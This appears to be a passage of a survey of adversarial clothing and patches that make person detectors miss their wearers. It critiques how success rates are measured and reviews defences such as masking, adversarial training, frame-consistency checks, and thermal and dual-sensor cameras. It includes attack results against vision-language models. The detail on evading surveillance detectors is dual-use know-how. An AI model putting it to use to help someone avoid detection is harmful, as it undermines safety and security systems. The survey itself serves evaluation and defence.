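Small choices in how a garment is reproduced can greatly change its success rate. In the *AdvTiles* test, AdvTexture's success rate rose from 39.1% to 96.9% when the team repeated the pattern over the whole outfit. Hu and colleagues designed AdvTexture to be repeated this way, so the higher figure is fairer.

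Zhou's team ran the attack designers' code with its original settings. Yan's and Li's teams each rebuilt the competing attacks in their own renderers. A rebuilt attack may be weaker than the original because the team rebuilding it has little reason to spend weeks tuning it.

Yan's results contain a sign of this. A pattern normally works best on the detector it was optimised against, but several of the rebuilt rivals did better on the other one:

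| Rival design | Tested on | Optimised against that detector | Optimised against the other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch | YOLOv8 | 28.4% | 47.8% |
| AdvTexture | YOLOv8 | 26.6% | 39.4% |
| AdvCaT | YOLOv8 | 11.4% | 15.8% |
| UV-Attack | Faster R-CNN | 43.3% | 52.0% |

The "other detector" is Faster R-CNN in the first three rows and YOLOv8 in the last. An attacker with full access to YOLOv8 should be able to do at least as well as one who has never used it, so the optimisation of these copies probably stopped well short of what the designs can do. VFACamou itself did best on whichever detector it was optimised for.

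Even a perfect copy of a rival's attack would be at a disadvantage, because each team designs its own attack for certain conditions and then tests every attack in them. Zhou's team optimised its outfit for cameras at elevation angles of 40° to 70°, and Yan's optimised for small, distant figures. AdvCaT's designers planned for neither. Its low scores in those tests show that it does not generalise to those conditions, but they are weak evidence of which method is better when both are designed for the same camera.

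### How much evidence is in a video?

Tests on real people avoid some of these problems but are usually small. For AdvTexture, Hu and colleagues filmed three people in each garment, once indoors and once outdoors, and took 32 frames from each of the six videos. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 test of adversarial clothes had two wearers, and its percentages are consistent with a total of 128 frames. Yan's team filmed one person from a drone.

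A formula shows how much the similarity between frames of one video weakens such a test. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two frames from the same video. If a test has n frames, with m from each video, it is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames. None of these papers reports ρ, but it is easy to see how much it matters. AdvTexture's T-shirt succeeded in 77% of its 192 frames. The right-hand column gives the approximate 95% margin of error for that figure.

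| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent frames | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 192 | ±6 points |
| 0.1 | 47 | ±12 points |
| 0.5 | 12 | ±24 points |

Filming for longer hardly helps, because by this formula a single video never provides more information than 1/ρ independent frames would. Li and colleagues recorded about a minute in each of three places, or some 1,800 frames per video. If ρ is 0.5, each of those videos provides about as much information as two independent frames.

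More videos of the same person don't solve the problem either, because a result for one person may not hold for another. UV-Attack, for example, did worse on a new wearer. Most designs have also been printed as only one or two outfits, so the effects of differences in printing and sewing remain untested.

### Digital scores against physical ones

A paper may calculate its digital and physical success rates by different rules. Li and colleagues criticise earlier work for using an IoU threshold of 0.5, which they say overstates success, and they give digital results at thresholds down to 0.01. Their physical comparison of several detectors nevertheless uses 0.5. The 82% that real clothes achieved against the R-CNN detector should therefore be compared with the digital score of 92.75% at 0.5, not the 85.8% at 0.1. On that comparison, the success rate fell by about 11 points from simulation to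 cloth, rather than four.

The ranking of defences can also change between digital and filmed tests. Zhang and colleagues tested one set of clothes against nine defended versions of Faster R-CNN. Jedi, a defence that looks for unusually complex image regions and paints over them, ranked first in the digital test but fifth on film, where the clothes defeated it in 87.5% of frames. The team concludes that Jedi's good digital result depended on unrealistic rendering.

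Physical results for AdvCaT conflict, as the digital ones do. Its designers reported a success rate of 86% for people turning on the spot, while Li and colleagues, who had a competing design, reported 25% for people moving freely.

### Replications and shared benchmarks

No team without a design of its own appears to have remade one of these garments and repeated the original test. The 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues confirms that full-body patterns can work on film, but it used a new pattern, and three of its authors also designed AdvTexture.

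A shared benchmark would at least keep the test conditions the same. *PADetBench* (2024) is an attempt at one for physical attacks on object detectors, but none of the four papers in the comparison uses it, and each has its own test images. Liang and colleagues offer a common test for more recent models, but it uses a pasted square instead of a garment.

### Do the garments work on current models?

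Three of the four detectors in the comparison date from 2015 to 2018, and YOLOv5 is from 2020. Liang and colleagues came closest to testing older garments on current models, though only as a by-product of their work. Their photographs included people in adversarial T-shirts from an existing collection, optimised against older detectors. Before adding any new patch, the team ran each of the 11 models on 41 of these photographs. Nine models detected the person every time, one missed one person and another missed two, so the old patterns had no visible effect.

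A model that detected everyone in the 41 photographs could still have a true miss rate of up to about 7%. The photographs also show printed shirts rather than whole outfits like those of AdvCaT or UV-Attack.

Digital tests of fuller designs give mixed results. On YOLOv9, from 2024, Yan and colleagues measured success rates of 0.1% for AdvCaT, 5.1% for UV-Attack and 12.2% for AdvTexture, all optimised against Faster R-CNN. VFACamou reached 56.3%. The AdvTiles team optimised a texture against YOLOv8 and got 63.2% on YOLO26, from 2026. UV-Attack reached about 60% on ViTDet, a detector built on a different type of network, but did much worse on the most accurate version of Co-DETR that Li and colleagues tried. The ViTDet and Co-DETR results are for a stationary person.

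Current detectors are still not safe from an attacker who has their weights. When Liang and colleagues optimised new patches against new models, many of the patches worked. They tested conventional detectors and small vision-language models, which take an image and a written request and can answer with the coordinates of a box.

They also used a better baseline than most earlier studies. They first pasted a plain grey square where the patch would go and kept only the images in which the model still found the person, to allow for misses that any square would cause. The success rate is the share of those images in which the adversarial patch then caused a failure. Suppose a grey square defeats a detector in 20 of 100 images, and a patch defeats it in the same 20 and 40 more. The raw rate is 60%, and subtracting the baseline gives 40%. The new measure gives 40 out of 80, or 50%, because it excludes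 the first 20 images, in which the patch's own effect can't be measured.

| Model | Type | Failures | No box at all | Box in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | detector | 78.3% | 72.8% | 5.5% |
| YOLO26s | detector | 65.3% | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| YOLO-World | detector | 18.2% | 15.6% | 2.5% |
| InternVL3-2B | vision-language | 57.7% | 56.7% | 1.0% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | vision-language | 55.2% | 53.4% | 1.9% |
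| Qwen3-VL-2B | vision-language | 20.1% | 0% | 20.1% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | vision-language | 14.3% | 0% | 14.3% |

Switching to a vision-language model does not guarantee better protection. InternVL3 and PaliGemma begin their answer with a special symbol that indicates a box, and a patch that makes this symbol unlikely removes the box. Qwen3-VL and LFM2.5-VL write the coordinates as ordinary text whether or not they find the person, so a patch can only move the box to the wrong place. This happens less often but is harder for the rest of the system to detect.

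For vision-language models, the success rate also depends on the wording of the request. A patch against MiniCPM-V 4.6 succeeded in 9.2% of images with the wording used during optimisation and in 42.7% with a different wording. For LFM2.5-VL, new wordings cut the rate from 14.3% to about 2% or less.

The choice of photographs also affects the success rate. On street scenes filmed from a car, the rate fell from 65.3% to 38.7% for YOLO26s but rose from 78.3% to 86.1% for YOLO11s.

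All these patches were digital, the attacker had full access to each model, and the vision-language models had at most about three billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones. No team appears to have published a test of a printed full-body garment against any vision-language model.

### What a trustworthy test would report

The same people should walk the same route three times, once in the garment, once in plain clothes, and once in a meaningless pattern with similar colours. Several of the papers above leave out the last two walks, although filming them takes little more than an extra hour. The testers should also name the printer, the material and the camera, whose effects Wang, Liu and colleagues describe.

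Researchers comparing garments should make the rival ones from the original designers' files and optimize every method for the same range of cameras, poses and sizes. If they have to recreate a garment, they should first reproduce its published score under the published conditions, as Li's team nearly did for AdvCaT. A low score in the new test would then be less likely to reflect a faulty copy.

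Testers should report results at several confidence and IoU thresholds, and count frames with no box separately from frames with a badly placed box. They should also report the share of clips in which the detector never finds the wearer. They should test at least one current detector that is unknown to the attacker, and choose it before seeing any results.

Margins of error should be based on the number of wearers and videos. Measuring a success rate of around 70% to within 10 points takes about 80 independent frames. If each video provides as much information as two independent frames, each garment needs about 40 videos, spread over many wearers. Publishing the footage would let other teams check the count and test newer detectors on it.

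## Can defenders use motion, training or other sensors?

Defenders can use all three, but none has yet stopped full-garment patterns reliably. Training a detector on simulated attacks has worked best so far, raising average precision against two well-known clothing patterns from almost zero to between 56% and 60%. Masking suspicious areas mostly fails because the pattern covers most of the body. There is little evidence on how well checks across video frames work for clothed people. Adding a thermal camera may not be enough, since a single garment has already evaded detection by visible-light and thermal cameras together.

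### Masking a pattern that covers the body

A masking defence looks for a patch in each image and removes or weakens it before the detector runs. LGS dampens areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. IDBD and Jedi search for unusually complex detail, while SAC and NapGuard use networks trained to recognise patches. All five work only if the patch stands out from its surroundings and removing it leaves enough of the person visible. Masking a cardboard square that someone holds up leaves the head, arms and legs, but even a perfect mask over a patterned shirt and trousers leaves little more than the head, hands and shoes, so the detector may still miss the person.

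The defences FNC and APE limit unusually strong responses inside the detector's network, which helps only if the pattern causes such responses. UDF, another defence, surrounds every image with a border that its designers optimised to counteract patches, so it depends on new attacks resembling the ones they optimised it against.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that these defences looked good because researchers had tested them on small patches. They pasted square patches onto photographs of people and protected Faster R-CNN with FNC, which makes no explicit assumption about patch size. At the usual patch size, the protected detector's average precision stayed above 53%, compared with 37.3% without protection. When they made the patch 1.5 times as wide (2.25 times the area) and optimised it against the protected detector, FNC no longer helped.

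An adaptive attack is optimised against the defence as well as the detector. In the same experiment, large patches made for the unprotected detector did much less damage, and average precision stayed above 60%. A defence tested only against attacks that don't account for it may therefore look much stronger than it is. Adaptive attacks have also undermined defences that randomly transform the input, by using EOT to average over the random changes.

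### One set of clothes against nine defences

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested nine defences against adversarial clothes instead of patches. They optimised the colours of a shirt and trousers on a simulated person, without requiring the result to look natural. On Faster R-CNN, the undefended detector had an average precision of 88.5% when the clothes had a harmless random pattern. With adversarial patterns, every defended version scored below 6%, although defeating two of the defences, FNC and adversarial training, required an adaptive attack. On FCOS, a detector with a different design, no defence scored above 7%.

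The team then optimised one pattern jointly against three versions of Faster R-CNN: undefended, with FNC, and with adversarial training. They had the pattern printed and sewn into clothes, and filmed two wearers turning in a circle. The table also includes filmed results for clothes made to fool only the undefended detector.

| Defence | Average precision, joint pattern (digital) | ASR, clothes made for the undefended detector (filmed) | ASR, joint clothes (filmed) |
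|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 11.1% | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | 0.8% | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| UDF | 1.7% | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| LGS | 1.2% | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | 17.2% | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| APE | 0.4% | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| SAC | 0.6% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NapGuard | 0.6% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| FNC | 3.7% | 95.3% | 98.4% |

Adversarial training, IDBD and LGS worked fairly well in filmed tests against an attacker who had not planned for any defence. The jointly optimised clothes defeated all three in most frames, with no measurable loss of effectiveness against the undefended detector. The joint optimisation used only two of the nine defences, so an attacker does not need to know exactly which one is running. However, all the filmed tests used Faster R-CNN, and the attacker had full access to it.

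With SAC or NapGuard, the filmed results were exactly the same as with no defence, for these clothes and for two other sets, probably because neither defence recognised the clothing as a patch. In the digital test, SAC cut average precision on people wearing the harmless random pattern from 88.5% to 48.5%, presumably because it mistook their clothes for a patch and removed them from the image. A masking defence that reacts to large patterns therefore risks hiding anyone in a busy print from the detector.

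The defences did best when the wearer stood side-on to the camera, with less of the pattern visible. From the front, the joint clothes succeeded in more than 80% of frames against every defence. LGS and UDF improved markedly beyond six metres, while IDBD and Jedi worked better close up. Averaged over all viewing angles, the clothes succeeded in more than 20% of frames against every defence at every distance.

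Zhang and colleagues conclude that the nine defences share a weakness and that future ones need to be tested on clothes as well as patches. Because the test had only two wearers, small differences in the table, such as the five points between adversarial training and IDBD, mean little. The evidence that all nine defences are weak is much stronger, because even the best one failed in nearly two thirds of frames.

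### Training on simulated attacks

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. During training, the software repeatedly attacks its own images and adjusts the network to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, it solves

minimise over θ: E[max over δ: L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

where θ stands for the network's weights, x is a training image, y is the correct set of boxes and L is the detector's error. The inner maximisation looks for the most harmful change δ that the rules allow, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. The defence assumes that real attacks will resemble the changes allowed in training.

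The version that Zhang and colleagues tested allowed only faint noise, at most 4 steps on the 255-step scale of pixel values. Clothing differs from this in every way, since its changes are strong and confined to the person. Simply training with large, strong patches does not work either, possibly because they destroy so much of each object that the network has too little left to learn from. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, combine both kinds of change. For each training image, their software does the following:

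1. It gives each object a 50% chance of receiving a square patch at a random place in its box.
2. It divides the square into 64 smaller ones and keeps the 32 where changes to the pixels affect the detector's error most.
3. It changes the pixels in those squares by up to 64 steps.
4. It adds faint noise of up to 4 steps to the whole image.

If a person's box is twice as tall as it is wide, the retained squares cover only a tenth of it. The training images therefore look nothing like someone in a full adversarial outfit, but training on them still helped against such outfits. The table gives average precision for Faster R-CNN. The attacker had full access to each defended detector.

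| Defence | Ordinary photographs | 2019 patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| FNC | 96.8% | 53.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Training with faint noise only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT roughly doubled the best earlier result on AdvTexture and added 17 points on AdvCaT. Two other tables in the paper list the AdvTexture figure as 63.3%, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison. Training with whole patches and no noise gave 1.6% on AdvTexture. Adding noise raised this to 24.9%, and choosing the most sensitive squares accounted for the rest of the gain.

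Accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points on ordinary photographs of people but rose from 86.4% to 92.5% on simulated people in plain clothes. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for the noise-only method. The method starts from a network that has already had adversarial training on a large image collection. No such network was available for the YOLO detectors, so the team left them out, although many of the attacks in earlier sections target YOLO.

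The gains also varied from one detector to another:

| Detector with PBCAT | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| FCOS | 55.1% | 26.0% |
| DN-DETR | 16.8% | 56.8% |

Li, Zhu and colleagues have only limited evidence from real clothing. They ran the trained Faster R-CNN on four existing videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes and report that it found the wearers in most frames, but they give no count. The garments predate PBCAT, so this was not an adaptive attack. In the October 2025 study, clothes made for the undefended detector also had little effect on a detector with adversarial training, with a success rate of 5.5%, until the attackers took the training into account.

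Comparing the two studies also suggests that PBCAT's scores may overstate its robustness. The noise-only method scored 30.5% and 39.6% in the PBCAT tests but only 6% against the clothes of Zhang and colleagues. AdvTexture has to repeat and AdvCaT has to look like camouflage, whereas Zhang and colleagues let the optimiser choose every colour freely. Differences in image size and other settings may explain part of the gap. Still, PBCAT would probably also do worse against a freely coloured outfit, though neither study tested this.

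### Comparing neighbouring frames

A person walking across the view at one metre per second moves 4 cm between frames at 25 frames per second. If the person is 170 cm tall and appears 200 pixels high, this movement is about five pixels. A box 70 pixels wide should therefore overlap its previous position with an IoU of about 0.87. If the box disappears in the middle of an empty pavement, something is wrong, because a person there could not have moved out of sight within one frame.

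*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) applies this idea to cars. The software compares the detections in the current frame with those in an earlier reference frame. If they differ too much, it flags a possible patch and starts a second stage of processing. Otherwise it does nothing more, which saves computing and leaves ordinary performance unchanged.

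This check works if the patch comes into view between the two frames. But a person can put on an adversarial shirt before entering the picture. If the detector never finds them, its results are consistent from frame to frame, so there is no inconsistency to detect.

Movement helps the defender when it makes the pattern fail occasionally. A consistency check could have used such failures in 29 of the 48 clips of walks filmed by Zhou and colleagues, where the detector found the wearer at least once. In the other 19, it never did. When the pattern was optimised without the sequence loss, the detector found the wearer at least once in 46 clips. Garments designed on still images are therefore probably more vulnerable to such checks than garments designed for whole walks.

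A person's detection box can disappear without an attack, because detectors also lose people in plain clothes and pedestrians walk behind vans and pillars. A check that reacts to every lost box would therefore produce many false alarms, while one that waits for several suspicious changes gives the wearer of adversarial clothes time to pass. Measuring this trade-off would require testing the check on people in both adversarial and ordinary clothes, and published tests of that kind are hard to find, if any exist. The nearest evidence comes from AdvSerial, whose clothes still raised the miss rate of a system that uses past frames and several cameras.

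A defender could also look for movement without recognising people. Optical flow estimates how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next, so it might reveal a moving body that the detector has missed. But adversarial patches can disrupt optical flow as well. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) tested two defences that find and remove such patches. Both made the flow less accurate in ordinary scenes, and they made all but one of the flow methods more vulnerable to attack. Removing patches before checking for motion could therefore weaken the check.

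An attacker who knows about a temporal check could, in principle, train the pattern with a loss that penalises sudden changes between frames as well as confident detections. This is harder because the pattern must meet both goals while the cloth moves, but it means defenders can no longer assume that attacks are inconsistent over time. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) reports that a patterned umbrella designed in this way to lure a tracking drone closer could evade recent consistency checks. The result shows that such checks can fail, but not how easily clothing could defeat them, because an umbrella keeps its shape far better than a shirt.

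### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records heat radiation, so the printed colours that fool an ordinary camera have little effect on it. Defenders assume that a warm body will always stand out, and covering it completely with insulation is a poor way to hide it. In *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that fully insulated clothing lowered the average precision of YOLOv3 by 22.8%, while an optimised arrangement of insulating material lowered it by 64.6%. Apparently, the detector still recognises a uniformly cool figure as a person but can miss one with the right pattern of warm and cool areas.

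In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (August 2026), Zhu, Huang and colleagues designed a version on a 3D model. They built the model's surface from real thermal photographs and optimised where to put pieces of insulating material inside a coat. The coat looks ordinary to the eye. Eight volunteers turned on the spot three, five or seven metres from the camera, and the team checked 6,000 frames from 100 videos. The table gives the share of frames in which YOLOv9 missed the wearer, at a confidence threshold of 0.7.

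| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Insulating pieces placed at random | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Optimised | 80.1% | 76.9% |

The two control rows make this one of the better-designed tests in the field. They show that the optimised arrangement adds roughly 54 percentage points to what random insulation achieves. The high confidence threshold favours the attack, but it applied to all three kinds of clothing.

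The coat's pattern fades in hot weather, above about 30 °C, because the insulated areas are then nearly as warm as the body. Its success rate fell quickly beyond eight metres. The rate was 81% when the wearer stood with arms hanging down, as in the 3D model, but 61% with arms crossed. Sitting instead of standing changed the rate by less than five percentage points in either arm position, a much smaller change than for the printed T-shirt of 2020.

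The coat was also much weaker against detectors that its makers had not used. It succeeded in 50% of frames on YOLOv8 and 19% on DINO, a detector with a different design. A second coat, optimised against three detectors together, reached 68% and 57%.

Defences developed for visible light helped little in the digital tests. The best was a simple form of adversarial training, in which a tenth of the training images showed the attack. It reduced the attack's success rate from 86% to 75%. Using a larger share of such images lowered average precision on ordinary images by more than 10%, far more than the 0.8 points lost with PBCAT. PBCAT has not had a comparable test on thermal images, so it is unclear whether it would avoid the larger loss there.

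Much of this evidence comes from a single research group, which is a reason for caution. Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University co-wrote both thermal studies, the October 2025 defence study and PBCAT, as well as AdvTexture and AdvCaT. The group's knowledge of the attacks helps it test defences properly, but few outsiders have checked the results.

### Event cameras

Each pixel in an event camera works separately and signals when its brightness rises or falls by a certain proportion, so the camera records changes rather than still pictures. *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation in which a change of 0.2 in the logarithm of the brightness triggers an event. This means brightening by about 22% or darkening by about 18%. Event cameras react within microseconds, whereas an ordinary camera may leave 30 milliseconds between frames,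 during which a car at 60 km/h travels half a metre.

A motionless person in steady light produces hardly any events, so the detector depends on movement. A walking person cannot avoid producing an outline, but clothing with strong contrasts also produces events as it moves, and these can disrupt the shape that the detector has learned. Lin and colleagues optimised a black and white pattern over recorded human movements. In simulation, covering only the legs hid the person in 21.9% of short sequences, compared with 4.7% for the upper body alone and 63.1% for the whole body. The legs may matter more than the upper body because they move more.

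For the physical test, the team printed the pattern on paper and made the sheets into a suit. The table gives the share of sequences in which the detector failed to find the wearer. The two ordinary outfits appear only in the indoor test.

| Confidence threshold | Ordinary outfit 1, indoors | Ordinary outfit 2, indoors | Adversarial, indoors | Adversarial, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.3% | 0% | 74.3% | 46.0% |
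| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 37.9% | 21.6% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average precision for the adversarial suit indoors was 0.0% at every threshold, even though lowering the threshold seems to defeat the attack. The correct boxes must therefore have scored lower than many false ones, which would make them useless for an alarm. However, the detector was easy to fool because it was already poor at detecting people in ordinary clothes. Its average precision for them was only 9% to 19%, far below that of the visible-light detectors in the PBCAT study.

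Paper also creases differently from cloth, and the outdoor test that produced the 46.0% figure did not include ordinary clothing for comparison. The experiment shows that movement alone does not protect an event-based detector. It is still unknown how well a cloth garment would work against a better detector.

### One garment against two sensors

Combining a visible-light camera with a thermal one should defeat a garment designed to fool only one of them. The thermal coat looks normal in visible light, and an ordinary printed shirt barely changes the wearer's heat pattern. The defence depends on no garment being able to carry both patterns.

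That assumption no longer holds, because clothing can now evade visible-thermal detectors. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) divided a shirt and trousers into small areas, each with either printed colour or a metal film that changes its thermal appearance. They optimised the choice of material and the colours together. They then filmed five volunteers wearing the clothes indoors and outdoors, from all sides and at distances of 2 to 15 metres, and sampled 5,220 pairs of images from 116 videos.

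They tested three detectors that merge the two images at different stages, and a pair of separate YOLOv11 detectors, one per camera. The table gives the share of people each detector missed.

| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Adversarial clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges the images first | 15.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
| Merges inside the network | 19.6% | 21.5% | 76.5% |
| Merges the final predictions | 15.3% | 15.3% | 79.2% |
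| Separate, visible | 9.4% | 8.8% | 61.2% |
| Separate, thermal | 11.6% | 9.7% | 64.4% |

The detectors in the first three rows each used both images and still missed the wearer about three times out of four. Eight added defences, including Jedi and NapGuard, left the attack's success rate at 70% or more.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, describe another garment, a black T-shirt that reveals a printed pattern when heated. The heat also forms a separate pattern for the infrared camera. They report a success rate above 80% in real scenes. In digital tests against YOLOv3, the attack succeeded 85.4% of the time on one set of infrared images but only 54.4% on one set of visible images, so the visible pattern appears weaker.

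Keeping the choice of detector secret gives a defender some protection. In digital tests by Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, patterns made for one merging detector fooled the separate YOLOv11 pair in at most 1% of images. But a pattern optimised against all four detector arrangements fooled that pair in 96.2% of images. It also fooled four other arrangements, which it had not been optimised against, in 76% to 99% of images.

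Another advantage of separate detectors is that an alarm can go off when either one finds a person. The study does not report how often both missed the same person at the same moment, but the two physical rates limit the possible range. If those rates come from the same image pairs, both detectors missed the wearer in between 25.6% and 61.2% of pairs, or about 39% if their misses were independent. The alarm would therefore respond to the wearer in between 39% and 74% of pairs, but it would also pass on both sensors' false alarms.
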